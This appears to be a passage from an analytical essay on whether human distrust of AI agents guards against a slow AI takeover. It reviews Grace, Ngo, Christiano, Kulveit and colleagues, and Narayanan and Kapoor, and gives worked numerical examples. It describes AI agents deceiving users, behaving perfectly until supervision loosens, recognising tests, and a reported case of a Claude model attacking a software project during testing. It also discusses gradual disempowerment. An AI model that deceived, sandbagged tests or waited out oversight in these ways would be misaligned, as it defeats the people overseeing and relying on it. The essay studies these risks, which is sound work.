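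Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, described in 2024 how trust in AI systems might grow after they are hired. In Ngo's scenario, artificial general intelligences, which can match people across the full range of mental work, deceive people into thinking it is safe to deploy them widely. As personal assistants, they give users biased information and manipulate their emotions, and users delegate more and more important decisions to them, including the design of more advanced AI. Eventually the assistants effectively control large corporations. Users who are fond of an assistant may stop asking whether it is safe, and Ngo points out that many users already feel romantic attachment to chatbots such as Replika.

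AI Impacts counters that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far more capable than they are, even when it makes many decisions for them. A route planner, for example, chooses every turn, but the driver still ends up where they wanted to go. This is good evidence about tools but much weaker evidence about agents, because a route planner has no goals of its own.

In Grace's imagined world, persuasive AI systems fail to talk people into handing them power mainly because everyone understands the systems' goals. Her trust argument instead assumes that people do not know AI systems' goals. Distrust based on ignorance is probably easier to overcome, since each month of good service seems to show people more about what those goals are.

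An AI's statements about right and wrong may also be a poor guide to what it will do. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test. But when the institute asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested, which makes their better behavior harder to interpret.

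Grace's reasoning still holds, but it depends on the user's estimate of the chance of betrayal, *q* in the inequality. A deceptive agent can lower that estimate without becoming any safer.

A long track record is limited evidence that an agent can be trusted. Suppose a buyer could choose among 1,000 agents, of which 900 are sound, 90 are careless, and 10 are deceptive. Within a year, nine in ten of the careless agents will do something visibly wrong, but the deceptive ones will behave perfectly until they have more power.

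| Kind of agent | At the start | With a clean record after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 900 | 900 |
| Careless | 90 | 9 |
| Deceptive | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 919 |

The share of bad agents has fallen from 10% to about 2%, so the buyer is right to feel safer. The year of good service has removed most of the ordinary risk, but the risk of betrayal has not fallen, because deceptive agents now make up 1.09% of those left, up from 1%. Supervision that loosens in stages, as in Utah's pilot, has the same problem. It catches careless systems early, but a deceptive one can wait until there are fewer reviews.

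The best defense of the trust argument is that a careful buyer would not let good conduct alone push the estimated chance of betrayal below 1%, and would keep refusing the agent wherever a betrayal could be ruinous. But people would have to reason this way in practice, and the survey finding that two-thirds of people rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy gives some reason to doubt that they would.

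A track record is better evidence of trustworthiness if the agent had real chances to do harm and passed them up. Buyers could stage such chances as tests. If half of the deceptive agents failed the test, five deceptive agents would remain among 914, or about 0.55%. Three rounds that each caught half of the remaining deceptive agents would bring the share to about 0.14%, below the 0.25% at which the user in the earlier example hires the agent. But an agent that recognizes the first test will probably recognize the next two, and the newer Claude models' remarks about being tested suggest that tests will have to become more convincing.

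Direct verification would avoid this problem. If engineers could reliably determine a system's goals by examining its internal workings, they could catch a deceptive agent that had never misbehaved. Buyers could then hire the aligned agents and keep refusing the others.

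## Does distrust protect people in a slow takeover?

Engineers cannot yet read an AI system's goals from its internal workings, so for now distrust can at most delay the handover of work to AI agents. A delay would help little against a sudden takeover, but it could matter a great deal in a slow one because people would have longer to notice that they were losing influence and to respond.

### What people could do with more time

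In the 2022 post, Grace writes that if AI does only a small share of the world's thinking for an extended period, humanity will have better prospects for "controlling a slow-moving AI power grab". She imagines that share growing over several decades until AI does most of the thinking, by which time people have long experience of AI systems trying to grab power. In the 2023 interview with Hear This Idea, she added that a slower rollout gives people more chances to see hints of danger and respond, though she thought a gradual future could still go either way.

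Suppose AI agents make 1% of a society's important decisions, and their share doubles every year. They will make half of them within six years. If distrust slows the doubling to once every two years, reaching half will take a little over eleven years. The delay of more than five years protects people only if they use it, for instance to learn how to verify AI systems' goals or to pass laws on which decisions AI may make.

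The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman make a similar argument for going slowly. They modelled the adoption of a new technology that might do great harm, and found that gradual adoption is best for society. If the possible harm is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, although buyers usually adopt a product faster when it improves.

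### Making AI systems compete for users

In 2024 Grace and Nathan Young restated the hopeful view for AI Impacts, in reply to the argument that AI will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will leave most decisions to it and lose control of the future. They argued that a company is more competent than any one of its customers, yet people avoid being overpowered by companies. People could likewise keep track of which AI systems are trustworthy and make the systems compete for users.

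Switching to another AI usefully rewards developers for building trustworthy systems, but unlike giving the job to a person, it leaves just as many decisions with AI as before.

The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because companies are made up of people. An accountant can refuse to sign false accounts, and an engineer can go to a newspaper. Grace mentioned in 2022 that this might be why corporations have not destroyed the world, since their human members make them easier to control. A company staffed by AI agents would have few or no such people. In the 2023 interview she also raised the possibility that corporations are taking over very slowly, and that AI would speed this up.

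### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

The fullest case that institutions will hold back is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors made little difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners got the full benefit only after rebuilding their factories around production lines and changing how they hired and trained workers.

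Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A major reason is safety, because it is hard to test a complicated model for every situation in which it will be used. Epic, a medical software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly "predicting" what the doctor already knew.

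This is close to Grace's trust argument, with hospitals and regulators in place of her single employer. Narayanan and Kapoor think the market will do most to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and came to lead the industry. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its license and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

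They admit that markets often fail at this. Mining, meatpacking and steamboat companies all cut corners on safety while other people suffered the consequences. Social media companies adopted recommendation algorithms quickly, partly because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. A slow takeover looks more like social media than like self-driving cars. When a driverless car hits someone, it is clear which company to blame, but there is no comparable accident when a city government relies on AI advice a little more each year.

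The prediction of slow adoption has held up better in some fields than in others. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026) examined whether AI is "normal" in this sense. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* (2026), report that he agreed with them about jobs, because growth was average and US unemployment was below 5%. He was far more worried about safety. They replied that they have different reasons for their views on jobs and on misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. A new company built around AI agents from the start does not have to wait either, because it has no old routines to change.

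Software is the clearest exception so far. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In a second piece that May, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues described mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Reliability may still hold agents back elsewhere. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

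Even if adoption is slow everywhere, it may not be safe. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an online forum, argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Electricity took decades to spread through factories, but unlike AI, it could not make decisions about what they produced.

### Losing influence without a betrayal

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how a slow change of this kind could end in catastrophe. Their thesis is that humans could lose control step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any AI seizing power. They make six claims:

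1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep it that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because nothing in society can run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where society already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
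5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. If people lose influence in every area, they may end up unable to command resources or even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, and the best evidence for that claim comes from oil states. A government funded by oil revenue depends less on taxing its citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a government funded by taxes on AI profits. Such a government might also not need human soldiers or police, who can refuse orders. Oil states are good evidence that a government's dependence on its citizens matters, but they don't show that losing this dependence always ends democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

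All six claims could hold even if every agent did exactly what its user asked, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that aligning individual systems is not enough. This is a serious problem for the trust argument, which relies on employers fearing betrayal. In the earlier example, the agent had an advantage of 10 over a human, but the employer turned it down because the cost of distrust was 25. If engineers could prove that the agent had the right goals, only the cost of checking its work, at most 3, would remain, and the agent would get the job. Better verification would protect people from misaligned agents, but it would also remove a reason for keeping humans employed.

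Until then, distrust helps whatever its motive. A company that keeps its human buyers because it fears being cheated still depends on humans.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to do slow damage, including greater inequality and democratic backsliding, but they think it unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They expect people and organizations to stay in charge, with more and more human work consisting of controlling AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this can last, because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they think a person who has to approve every action will either stop checking properly or lose out to a less careful competitor. They hope to keep control through audits, monitoring and automatic shutoffs, which depends largely on whether these can catch a gradual drift as well as a sudden fault.

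Paul Christiano described a similar loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that AI will make it much easier to achieve whatever people can measure, and that what they measure will increasingly differ from what they care about. Police forces, for example, might get better at reducing reported crime than at reducing actual crime. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but advisers would manipulate them into thinking their money had made a difference.

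Jenner and Treutlein cited Christiano's account in their reply to Grace. In the later discussion, one of them called it a more robust worry than a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Humans would own the whole economy on paper but find it harder and harder to get what they wanted. A commenter was not sure this would be worse than the present, since people already live among corporations and states that outwit them and are much better off than people in the stone age. The author answered that pursuing a rough measure of what people want may help up to a point and then start to hurt.

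Neither had evidence of where that point lies. But the commenter is probably right about the early years, and this makes the problem harder, because people will have little reason to become more suspicious if they grow richer while they lose control.

### When a rival uses the agent

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to wear down whatever caution remains, because firms and states that insist on strict human oversight will lose ground to those that don't.

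The earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose two firms are both offered the agent with an advantage of 10 and a total cost of 25. If only one uses it, the other loses 20 in business to its rival. Using the agent is now worth 30 to each firm, more than the total cost of 25. The table shows the result for one firm, compared with a world in which neither uses the agent.

| | Rival refuses the agent | Rival uses the agent |
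|---|---|---|
| Firm refuses | 0 | −20 |
| Firm uses it | +5 | −15 |

Each firm is better off using the agent, whatever its rival does. So both use it, even though they distrust it as much as ever, and each ends up 15 worse off than if both had refused.

A cautious firm can't count on its rival's agent going wrong in time. If the chance of betrayal is 1% a year, the rival has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and the cautious firm loses 20 in each of those years.

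The result depends on how much business is at stake. If a firm lost less than 15 by refusing, both firms would refuse. Distrust should therefore last longer at a water utility, whose customers can't easily leave, than at a trading firm.

Even a firm without a rival may use an agent that is bad for society, because other people would bear most of the loss from a betrayal. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that adoption is inefficient when firms don't bear all of the damage. In their model, a rule that treats every sector alike helps but usually doesn't solve the problem.

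Making a firm pay for the harm from a betrayal can stop it from using the agent, but the amount required is higher when the firm has a rival. With no rival, the firm would refuse the agent if the law made it bear more than 500 of the 2,000 in harm. With a rival, it would use the agent even under full liability, because the cost of 25 would still be less than the benefit of 30. It would refuse only if it expected to pay more than 2,500 for a betrayal, which is more than the harm itself. A rule that barred both firms from using the agent would work at once, and both would gain from it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a race to cut corners ends once regulation makes companies bear the costs of poor safety. In this example, that is true of the standards and inspections they recommend, but not of liability on its own.

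No regulator can impose such a rule on rival countries. Christiano expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for a race between countries, because a country that adopts unsafe AI will suffer most of the accidents itself. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, and armed forces have the strongest reason to fear falling behind.

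### Whether people would act in time

An AI can also deceive people slowly, and several of Grace's critics doubt that a slow takeover would be much safer. Byrnes wrote in a comment that he was not even confident that the risk was lower if change was slow, but he did not explain why there. Either Jenner or Treutlein complained that Grace's post gave no arguments for thinking slow change would be fine.

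Christiano offers two reasons for pessimism. First, people may not act until they get a clear warning, and if they are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. Distrust could make this worse, since careful employers would catch minor problems that might otherwise have alarmed everyone. Second, at some point people can no longer reverse their decision to rely on AI. In an AXRP podcast interview (2021), Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. People who wanted to go back would have nobody else to do the work, and the AI workers would be powerful enough to stop them. So people would have to act on their distrust early, while AI still seemed to be serving them well.

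Grace has doubts about how people would behave. She told Hear This Idea in 2023 that people had been slow to take up good masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. She said such behavior probably makes the outlook for AI worse, and that she was probably not allowing for it enough. A slow takeover would give people years to respond, while the pandemic gave them weeks. But people could see the number of pandemic deaths every day, whereas nobody publishes a daily count of decisions that have passed from people to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking similar measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised.

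### Grace on agents and tools in 2026

In April 2026 Grace returned to the comparison between agents and tools in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*. She thinks advanced AI differs from earlier technologies because it will make mental labor cheap and plentiful, and because it will fill the world with "new guys", her name for agents with goals of their own.

Grace writes that, until recently, every person was born with one brain's worth of thinking. Most people sell much of it but keep some to work out their political interests and negotiate for themselves. That will be harder when vastly more thinking is used against them. Grace doubts that either the increase in thinking or the arrival of agents with unknown values would threaten extinction alone. She worries that the two are coming together, so that most of the new thinking seems likely to end up with those agents.

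She also writes that agents are "a lot more economically valuable" than a set of tools that a person has to operate. This is in tension with her 2022 condition, which limited the trust argument to agents "only mildly more competent" than people with tools. Both can be true, because an agent that does the work no better may still be worth far more if it is cheap and never needs a person's attention. But an employer who compares the agent with a person will count those savings too. If agents are as valuable as Grace now says, the trust argument covers fewer jobs than it seemed to in 2022, mainly those in which a betrayal would be ruinous.

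Grace does not withdraw the trust argument in the essay, or even mention it. She had already presented the essay's ideas in a 2023 talk, the year after she published the trust argument. She still thinks nobody knows what the agents value, but expects people to create enormous numbers of them anyway.
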